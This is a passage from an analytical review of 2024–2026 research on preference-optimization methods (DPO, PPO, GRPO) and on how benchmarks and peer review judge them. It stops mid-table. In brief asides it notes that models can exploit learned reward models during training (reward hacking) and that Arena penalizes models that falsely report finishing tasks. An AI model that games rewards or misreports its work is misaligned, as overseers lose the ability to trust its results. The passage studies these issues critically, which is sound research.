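Researchers often describe MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as measures of alignment. Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) asked whether such benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it. They adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer.

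| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in supervision research | 0.78 |
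| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The capability score explains 71% of the variation in the 12 tests behind it, so a typical test among them correlates with it at about 0.84. MT-Bench's correlation is close to that, while Chatbot Arena's is clearly lower. Negative figures mean that more capable models did worse, for example by agreeing with users more readily. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and a developer could do this with any benchmark near the top of the table.

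The finding applies less directly to comparisons between preference methods. It comes from 26 models that range from very small to very large, whereas a paper on a new loss compares copies of the same model, which should have similar capabilities. Scores can still change a lot when capabilities are similar. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model the style GPT-4 prefers.

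A preference score can therefore rise because a model has become more capable or changed its style, and neither change makes it safer. A model trained with a loss that scores higher on AlpacaEval may give answers that people like better, but the score is almost no evidence of how the model responds to dangerous requests.

### When every reviewer trusts the same score

In the earlier example, method A is slightly better and method B writes longer answers. If each reviewer reads some answers from both and has a 60% chance of preferring A, a three-person committee would prefer A by majority 65% of the time. Two such committees would reach the same verdict only 54% of the time, so review would look very noisy. But the committees' errors are independent, so if the team behind A tried three conferences, there would be a 96% chance that at least one committee preferred A.

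Now suppose all the reviewers rely on the raw AlpacaEval score instead. Every committee would prefer B, so a repeat of the NeurIPS experiment would find perfect agreement on this question. But every committee would be wrong, and resubmitting would not help A, because the committees would share the benchmark's bias instead of making independent errors.

Preprints wouldn't solve the problem either, because developers who choose by the same leaderboard would also pick B. A researcher looking back would then see that reviewers and users had agreed, and might wrongly take this as evidence that the reviewers were right.

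The MT-Bench paper describes a similar problem with its automatic judge. When GPT-4 was shown a few example judgments, it gave the same verdict after two answers swapped places in 77.5% of cases, up from 65.0%. The paper still leaves the examples out by default, partly because of the extra cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy" and the examples might introduce new biases.

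We don't know how often this happens in conference review, because nobody seems to have measured how much benchmark scores sway the reviewers of preference papers, who also consider theory, novelty and writing. A benchmark also removes some noise. In the example, it would be a better guide than a three-person committee if it identified the better method in more than 65% of comparisons, which it probably does when one method is much better. The risk is greatest when two methods are close in quality but differ in something the judge rewards. DPO and SimPO may be such a pair, since only SimPO's loss adjusts for length.

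### Why benchmarks are still worth having

A public benchmark lets outsiders check a claim without waiting for a conference. If a team releases its model, anyone can run AlpacaEval on it and read the saved answers and verdicts. Blind voters also judge an unknown team more fairly than preprint readers do, since those readers can see the authors' names. Arena's voters learn which laboratory built a model only after they vote, though a team first has to get its model onto the site.

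Errors in a shared benchmark are also easier to find and fix than the errors of individual reviewers. AlpacaEval had kept the answers of more than 120 models, so Dubois and colleagues could correct all the models' scores at once. A conference can't correct its past decisions for the luck of which reviewers each paper got. Singh and colleagues could audit Chatbot Arena because most of the votes they needed were public. NeurIPS accepted their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in 2025, months after the preprint had led to a public dispute with Arena.

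But fixing a benchmark doesn't undo choices people made based on the old scores. The fix also helps only if researchers report the corrected scores and the remaining biases are smaller than the differences they want to measure.

### What papers and laboratories rely on in 2026

Academic papers still use the 2023 benchmarks. *FairJudge* (2026) credits MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena with establishing scalable ways to evaluate models. For AlpacaEval, Fan and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, as both baseline and judge, and their best model already beat the baseline 75% of the time after length correction. Using an old setup makes results comparable with earlier papers but keeps the old judge's biases. Fan and colleagues partly addressed these biases by adding a task in which models write database queries whose results a program can check.

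Laboratories pay for more recent evidence. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major laboratory uses Arena, and that its paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June. Arena also ranks agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and updated its methods for ranking them in November 2026. A preference paper may therefore persuade reviewers with a benchmark that has little influence on the largest developers. Smaller teams that can't afford private evaluations probably still consider that benchmark.

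Newer tests have not solved the basic problem. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that developers had found their models could score well by catering to a benchmark's rules, without having the ability the score was supposed to show. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that raising scores is expensive but well understood, while nobody has an equally clear method for creating meaningful benchmarks for the strongest models.

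Arena has also added an alignment ranking, which penalizes models for taking actions the user didn't request, attributing statements to the wrong source, or falsely reporting that a task is finished. This ranking comes closer to measuring safety than one based on general preferences between answers. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, which would help show whether this ranking measures something other than capability.

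## 2024 to 2026: controlled comparisons re-test the preference methods

Researchers who propose a new preference loss usually run the experiments that show it outperforming older methods. They choose the model and the data and decide how carefully to tune those older methods. Starting in 2024, several teams ran comparisons that held more of these choices fixed.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarizer

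A fair comparison with PPO needs a working version of PPO, which many groups outside the large laboratories didn't have. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarization system using open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size four times with different random seeds, using a single learning rate throughout without tuning it. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9B model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

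The team lists more than 20 details that have to be right. For example, a model marks the end of its answer with a special token. Many developers also use that token to pad short examples. Training ignores padding, so the model may never learn to stop.

Even with the details right, two runs of the 1B model earned high rewards but produced poor summaries. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, and one summary ran whole sentences together without spaces. A team that had trained PPO only once, with one of those seeds, could easily have concluded that the method doesn't work.

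Huang and colleagues also ran DPO on the same comparisons in the same order. At all three sizes, the DPO model's implicit reward predicted people's choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model did.

### PPO against DPO

By early 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude used RLHF with a reward model. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether DPO was really better or researchers had been running PPO badly. They compared the two methods on dialogue and safety with 7B Llama models, and on programming problems with Code Llama models of up to 34B.

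PPO beat DPO on most measures. On 100 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. A gap that size would arise by chance about one time in five, though human judges also leaned toward PPO (45 to 29). The gap was much larger on competitive programming, where the 34B model solved 15.2% of problems before training with either method, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO.

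The experiments also show how much PPO depends on its implementation. On introductory programming problems, a basic PPO setup cut the 34B model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages raised it to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference model to 44.4%. An iterated version of DPO scored 34.2%, which is better than the basic PPO setup but worse than the improved one.

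Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less than PPO. They kept its learning rate constant and normally varied only the batch size. They tried other values of β on two tasks and saw little change, but the model's drop from 15.2% to zero probably came from a damaging training run, which a lower learning rate might have prevented. The comparison shows that a well-built PPO can beat DPO at common settings, but not how well DPO can perform at its best settings.

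*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using the same starting model, the 13B version of Tülu 2, and the same labeled data. It repeated the comparison on five datasets and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8 overall and 91.8 on safety.

| Preference data | Overall, DPO | Overall, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
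| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average (p < 0.05). It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 points higher on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data. On the other four datasets, its average safety score was slightly lower than DPO's.

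The data mattered far more than the algorithm. Ivison and colleagues also used DPO to train models on 14 datasets, and the overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Training on Chatbot Arena's 2024 votes gave the lowest overall score and cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Developers who debated DPO and PPO but used whatever preference data was at hand were therefore probably focusing on the less important choice.

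### Eight losses with the same tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with seven alternatives. It trained every method in the same two stages and tried at least six values of β with each of four learning rates, which gave at least 24 combinations per method.

The ORPO results show why the common setup mattered. When the team trained an 8B Llama model in ORPO's usual single stage, the model won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after correction for length. Adding a separate fine-tuning stage before training with ORPO's preference term raised the win rate to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. The team also added a β parameter to ORPO and to a similar loss, ASFT, since neither had one. Tuning β raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43 points.

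The table shows each method's results with its best settings. GPT-4o judged the summaries, which came from a 3B model, and the Arena-Hard scores are for an 8B model.

| Loss | Type | Reddit summaries | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
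| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

Seven of the eight methods score within 2.4 points of each other on summaries. On Arena-Hard, SimPO and ORPO score slightly higher than DPO, but each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so their lead is weak evidence that they are better.

The clearest difference is between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the good answer's score and the bad one's. A pointwise loss pushes the good answer's score up and the bad one's down separately, and keeps pushing even when the gap is already wide. Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on Arena-Hard. If the type of loss made no difference, the four pairwise methods would take the top four places with a probability of 1 in 70, or 0.014, because there are 70 ways to choose four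 methods from eight. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same division with a 7B Mistral model, but not clearly with a 3B Llama model.

Their explanation is that pointwise losses use some of a model's limited capacity on pairs it already ranks correctly. On easy tasks the model has spare capacity, and on very hard ones neither type of loss does well, so the gap should appear mainly on tasks of medium difficulty. This explanation fits their results, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

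If the pairwise losses are about equally good, model quality depends little on which one reviewers happened to favor, though a lucky acceptance could still determine whose method became famous.

### Twenty variants with five seeds each

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) covered more of the DPO family than any earlier study. Li trained a 1.5B Qwen 2.5 model with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. Only the loss differed between methods. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. Li then measured accuracy on 1,319 other GSM8K problems. The table shows seven of the 20 methods.

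| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| β-DPO | 45.8% | 4.3 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | < 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if all the losses were equally good. Li therefore used a stricter threshold, 0.05/19 = 0.0026. At that threshold, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Eleven variants had a higher average than DPO and eight had a lower one.

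Li compares this to an earlier wave of variants in image generation. In 2018, Lucic and colleagues found that most new versions of generative adversarial networks did no better than the original when all were tested under the same conditions. NeurIPS accepted that paper, so a null result can get through review.

SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. Li used default settings instead of tuning each variant, and lists β = 0.1 for SimPO. The SimPO paper used values of 2 to 2.5, because its loss averages log-probabilities over tokens, which makes them much smaller. If the preferred answer's average log-probability is 0.2 higher, a β of 0.1 shrinks that lead to 0.02, far below the required margin of 0.5. Every pair would then have almost the same weight in training, however well the model already ranked the two answers.

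### How large a gain could the study have missed?

A result that isn't significant may mean that there is no difference, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. If two losses each have five runs with a standard deviation of 2.27 points, as DPO did, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

2.27 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 1.44 points.

At a threshold of 0.0026, a difference is significant only if it reaches about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points. A variant that was truly 4 points better than DPO would pass only about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would have to be nearly 8 points better. Li states that the design has 80% power to detect gains of 1 point, but with this much variation between runs, the chance of detecting a gain that small is below 1%.

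The study therefore rules out very large gains at these settings, but not gains of 2 to 4 points, which are about what many papers on new losses report. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points has an ordinary 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.9 points. These figures probably overstate ORPO's advantage, because the best of 19 variants was likely lucky. If all 19 were equally good, the top one would still score about 1.9 points above its true level.

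A software bug adds to the uncertainty, because the five runs for some loss functions may not have been independent. The program that ordered the training data ignored the seed, and for 12 of the 20 loss functions all five runs ended with exactly the same loss value. The tests always used the model's most likely answer, so identical runs should have had the same accuracy, but the table shows accuracy varying between runs for every loss function.

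Li fixed the bug and retrained several methods with three seeds each. DPO now averaged 49.1% and IPO 52.2%, and IPO's worst run (52.0%) beat DPO's best (49.6%). IPO had also beaten DPO by 2.6 points in the larger experiment. Three runs per method are too few for the difference to pass the strict threshold, but the two results together suggest that IPO has a small, real advantage on this task.

A more sensitive study would have been affordable. Detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power would take about 40 seeds for each loss, or 800 runs. Training and testing would cost roughly $1,300 at the running times and the $3 per GPU-hour that Li gives.

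### Rankings that change with scale

Li also trained some of the methods at other sizes.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | |
| Fine-tuning only | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
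| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller sizes but first at 7B, while fine-tuning alone drops from first at 1.5B and 3B to last at 7B. The 7B models were trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. LoRA made little difference at 3B, so Li attributes the reversal to scale.

Much of the difference in scores seems to come from how the models format their answers. The main score counts an answer only if it appears in a set format. The 3B starting model scored 10.7% by that rule but 62.9% when the marking program accepted a number in any format. Under the same lenient marking at 7B, DPO comes first and SimPO falls to fourth of the five. A developer who read only the strict scores might choose SimPO for mathematical ability when its main advantage was in following the answer format.

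The study mainly measured mathematics accuracy, so it is limited as evidence about whether a loss makes a model more helpful or honest, or makes it refuse dangerous requests. The differences between methods didn't carry over to other tasks. Five methods (four from the table and one reinforcement learning method) were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K at 1.5B, but only 0.5 points apart on a harder mathematics test. Li also ran three general reasoning tests, on which the trained models' averages differed by at most about 0.5 points at 1.5B and 0.7 points at 7B. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested general instruction following and again found the pairwise losses close, but neither study measured safety.

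### How a weak baseline creates a false winner

DPO has two main settings, the learning rate and β. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B parameters with many combinations of the two. They rated the models on an Elo scale similar to Chatbot Arena's.

For the 4B model, the best combination of settings scored about 295 points above the worst, so it would win 84.5% of comparisons between them. That gap is larger than DPO's total gain over supervised fine-tuning, which was 176 points. The worst settings left the model with a lower score than it started with.

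Suppose a new loss is exactly as good as DPO when both are well tuned. Its inventors tune it carefully but run DPO with settings a third of the way from best to worst. DPO then trails by about 98 points, and the new loss wins 64% of comparisons. This needn't be dishonest, since the inventors may have copied DPO's settings from a respected paper.

Settings copied from one experiment often don't suit another. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine combinations on chat benchmarks at each model size. The rankings for the two smallest models were negatively correlated with those for the three largest. Changing the preference data could alter the rankings even more. At 8B and 14B, the best combination on one dataset was the worst on another.

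Picking the settings with the lowest loss on held-out data, as developers often do, doesn't work well either. Those settings were never close to the best in later tests, and for the smallest model they were the worst on chat benchmarks. Short trial runs were more useful. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the combinations had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, so a team can tune its baseline without running every combination to the end.

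The team trained each combination only once, so some of the 295 points may be due to chance. Sensitivity also depends on the task. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) used DPO to teach the small GPT-2 model to recognize paraphrases. Changing β from 0.1 to 0.5 moved accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

Trying more settings for one method than another can make it look better even when the settings make no difference. If runs vary as much as DPO's did in Li's study, the best of ten will average 3.5 points above a typical run. A team that tries ten versions of its own loss, reports the best and runs DPO once can therefore expect a 3.5-point lead from luck alone. Reviewers see only the final table, so they would have to ask how many settings the team tried for each method.

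### Did the re-tests change practice?

Researchers kept proposing variants of DPO even though Ivison and colleagues had noted in June 2024 that comparisons had mostly found that the variants performed similarly. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) introduced another method, while observing that all of these methods need tuning, which is often resource-intensive. Fan and colleagues followed in May 2026 with ξ-DPO and again reported superior performance. Both papers at least try to make tuning easier, and the re-tests suggest that tuning is a real problem.

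Developers of open models mostly seem to have stayed with plain DPO. Even the Allen Institute for AI, whose own researchers had found PPO slightly better, used DPO for the preference stage of Tülu 3, released later in 2024, and published a new DPO dataset for its OLMo models in 2025. PPO's gain of 0.7 points may not have justified training a reward model and generating new answers throughout training. The institute did put a lot of work into preference data, which is consistent with the results of its comparison.

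None of this shows that the re-tests caused developers to ignore the variants. DPO was already the standard choice before most of the re-tests appeared, and nobody seems to have counted which losses released models use each year. Many developers were also moving to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which made the choice between preference losses less important.

### Where re-tests get published

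Major conferences accepted at least three of these comparisons. In 2024, ICML accepted the paper by Xu and colleagues, and NeurIPS accepted the one by Ivison and colleagues. Gorbatovski and colleagues posted their preprint in February 2025, but it did not appear at ICML until July 2026. The deadlines for NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026 passed in between, but it is not publicly known whether the team submitted to either.

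The two papers that appeared quickly each found a best method, while the slower one found that most methods performed about equally. Three papers can't establish a pattern, but we would expect this if reviewers prefer positive results. The slower paper also presents its positive finding, the difference between pairwise and pointwise losses, as its main result. Li cites two other broad comparisons from 2025, one in a conference's industry track and the other in a student workshop. Comparisons that no venue accepted are harder to find, so review is probably less favorable to re-tests than the record suggests.

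Some venues are designed for this kind of work. In the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018, researchers and students pick a published paper and check its claims. The challenge now works with *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with no annual deadline. TMLR asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some readers would be interested. It doesn't require novelty, so work without a new method can reach a large audience there. In 2023 it published BIG-bench and HELM, two widely used collections of tests for language models.

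However, none of the re-tests described here seems to have come through the challenge or TMLR, probably because a conference paper does more for a researcher's career than a paper in either of these. Cost is unlikely to be the main reason when the models are small, since training Li's 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours, or $90.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that conferences inevitably accept some misleading or incorrect papers, and even highlight a few, but have no robust way to correct them. The track they propose would give critical work the prestige of a conference and its own standards for review. They include a sample submission that criticizes a paper ICLR had chosen for a talk in 2025.

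Such a track could reduce the bias against negative results, because its reviewers couldn't reject a paper just for lacking a new method. It wouldn't reduce noise, so a second committee might still reject half of what the first accepted. The resulting delay could hurt a critique more than it would hurt a paper proposing a new method, since developers may have stopped using the criticized method by the time the critique appears.

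## 2024 to 2026: GRPO spreads through released models before formal review

GRPO is the algorithm most closely associated with the move to checkable rewards. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*, a preprint about a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The paper seems never to have appeared at a conference, and researchers still cited it as a preprint in August 2026.

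### How GRPO works

PPO's value network, which predicts how well an answer will turn out, is typically about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computing power. It is also hard to train, because the network has to predict the outcome at every token but the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

GRPO replaces the value network with an average. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a scoring system gives each answer a reward *r*. The advantage of answer *i* is

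*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If two of the four were right, the advantages would be 1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If all four were right or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

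Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO then uses PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers:

average of min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*) − β × KL divergence from a reference model.

The symbols ρ, ε and β mean the same as in RLHF with PPO.

Doing without a value network has drawbacks. The model has to write many answers to each question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if only the last line of a solution is wrong, the correct steps before it still get a negative advantage.

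GRPO raised the DeepSeekMath model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K. These figures compare the model before and after GRPO, so they don't show that it works better than PPO.

### Checkable answers and learned preferences

GRPO needs a reward for each answer, but the reward can come from any source. The DeepSeekMath team used a learned reward model, as in RLHF. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using GRPO with both learned and checkable rewards.

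The company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with rewards computed by a program that compared final answers with known solutions, ran code against test cases, and checked that the reasoning was between the right tags. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team avoided learned reward models for these tasks because a language model can learn to exploit them during long training.

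R1 itself went through supervised fine-tuning and two rounds of GRPO. The second round added two learned reward models. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by another of its models, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model also scored the reasoning. DeepSeek used these models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

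GRPO's success on mathematics is weak evidence that it is a good way to make a model helpful or safe. DeepSeek itself treated preference rewards much more cautiously than checkable ones.

Training runs described as GRPO also use very different settings. In R1's first round, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10, so a token in a good answer could become 11 times as likely before clipping had any effect. With the common setting of 0.2, clipping takes effect at 1.2 times.

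### From preprint to standard method

DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download in January 2025, eleven months after the GRPO preprint. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and R1's success. Other groups soon used GRPO too. A March survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), describes SWE-RL, a Meta project that used GRPO to train a model to fix software bugs.

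*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., April 2025) re-tested 17 mathematics models that other teams had trained with GRPO or similar algorithms. Ten of them started from small models that DeepSeek had released with R1. For those ten, DeepSeek had supplied the starting models as well as the evidence that persuaded people to try this kind of training.

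Free software also made GRPO easier to adopt, because libraries such as TRL, OpenRLHF and verl already supported PPO, which shares most of its objective with GRPO. By 2026 a small university team could train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on one GPU in about ten hours.

A conference decision could hardly have changed this, because developers could download R1 and test it themselves, which told them more than an acceptance would have. But R1 combined GRPO with a very strong starting model and a lot of computing power, so we can't tell from its success how much GRPO contributed. PPO also worked for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7B model that beat the standard instruction-tuned version of its starting model on five of the six tests that Hochlehnert and colleagues ran.

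### Peer review at Nature

Nature published a revised R1 paper in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. By then, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The new supplementary material gave R1's training cost for the first time, as $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the underlying model.

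R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper* reports that, in response to the reviewers, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and added technical details, including about the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, called the peer review a welcome precedent, because outsiders can't easily judge a model's risks unless its developers share how they made it. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*).

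Review therefore gave the public better information about R1, but it came too late to affect whether developers adopted GRPO. A later critique, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, objects that the paper still had limited safety tests and that test questions may have leaked into the training data.

The main text of the expanded paper also keeps a disputed interpretation. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, and the paper describes this as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation". Six months before the Nature publication, another preprint had shown that GRPO's formula could itself make answers longer.

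### Two biases in the formula

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a preprint posted two months after R1's release, identified two problems with the divisions in GRPO's calculations.

Because GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, each token in a long answer gets a smaller share of the advantage. In the example with four answers, suppose one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000. Both have an advantage of −0.58, but each token in the short one gets ten times the penalty. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, it favors short ones.

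Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation creates a difficulty bias by giving extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. If the model gets a question right once in 16 tries, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the division multiplies the advantages by 4.1. If it gets it right 8 times, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the multiplier is 2.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". In experiments with a 1.5B model, it kept accuracy about the same and made wrong answers substantially shorter. They also found the length problem in the PPO code of TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, where it predated GRPO. PPO's published formula doesn't have this problem, so a reviewer who checked only the math would have missed it.

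*RL in Name Only* (2025) also found the length bias in experiments. How much the bias matters depends on the model and the variant. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers it minor in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance, but larger in a later variant called GSPO. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), GRPO's averaging made training unstable for one small model, whose answers varied a lot in length, but not for another.

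The correction also shows that GRPO was less new than its fame suggests. Liu and colleagues note that their corrected advantage equals, up to a constant factor, that of RLOO, a method that compares each answer with the average of the others. In the example, RLOO gives the right answer an advantage of 1 and Dr. GRPO gives it 0.75. They trace RLOO to papers from 2019 and 2024, so it was available before R1, the famous model trained with GRPO.

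### Small tests and weak baselines

Liu and colleagues reported that their 7B model, Oat-Zero, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a record for its size. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it ten times and got an average of 28.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Luck in sampling answers is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The two teams used different test settings.

Such gaps are common because AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores varied by up to 15 points when they changed only the seed for generating answers, and by up to 8 points between computing clusters. They then re-tested the released models under the same conditions. The table gives results for some of the models based on DeepSeek's 1.5B model, with the standard deviation over ten runs of each test.

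| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% ± 4.6 | 24.7% ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% ± 5.5 | 24.0% ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% ± 4.3 | 27.0% ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but those gains disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. That may slightly underrate STILL-3, whose 6-point lead on AIME 2024, averaged over ten runs, is about 2.6 standard errors. But the lead shrinks to 1.7 points on the newer AIME 2025, and a standard error based on repeated runs doesn't reflect how much the result depends on which 30 questions are on the test.

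Reinforcement learning helped more when teams started from models without earlier instruction training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, scored 64.3% on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and three versions trained from it with reinforcement learning scored 76.5% to 79.4%. So the re-tests show that many reported gains were too large, but not that the approach fails.

Understating the starting model's score can also exaggerate a gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported a lower score for the starting model than its developers or independent testers had measured. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. Prabhu also worked on *A Sober Look*, so the two critiques aren't fully independent.

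### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025), one of those seven papers, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but set the reward for each answer by coin toss. The model's score on the 500 MATH problems still rose by 21.4 points. It rose by 24.1 points when only wrong answers were rewarded, and by 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the coin-toss or wrong-answer rewards, or got worse.

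Much of the gain depends on the starting score, which was 49.4% in this experiment. Liu and colleagues had found that the same model scored from 0% to 69.0% on these problems, depending on the template around the question. The table shows how the gains shrink if we keep Shao and colleagues' final scores but use a higher starting score.

| Starting score | Gain from random rewards | Gain from correct rewards |
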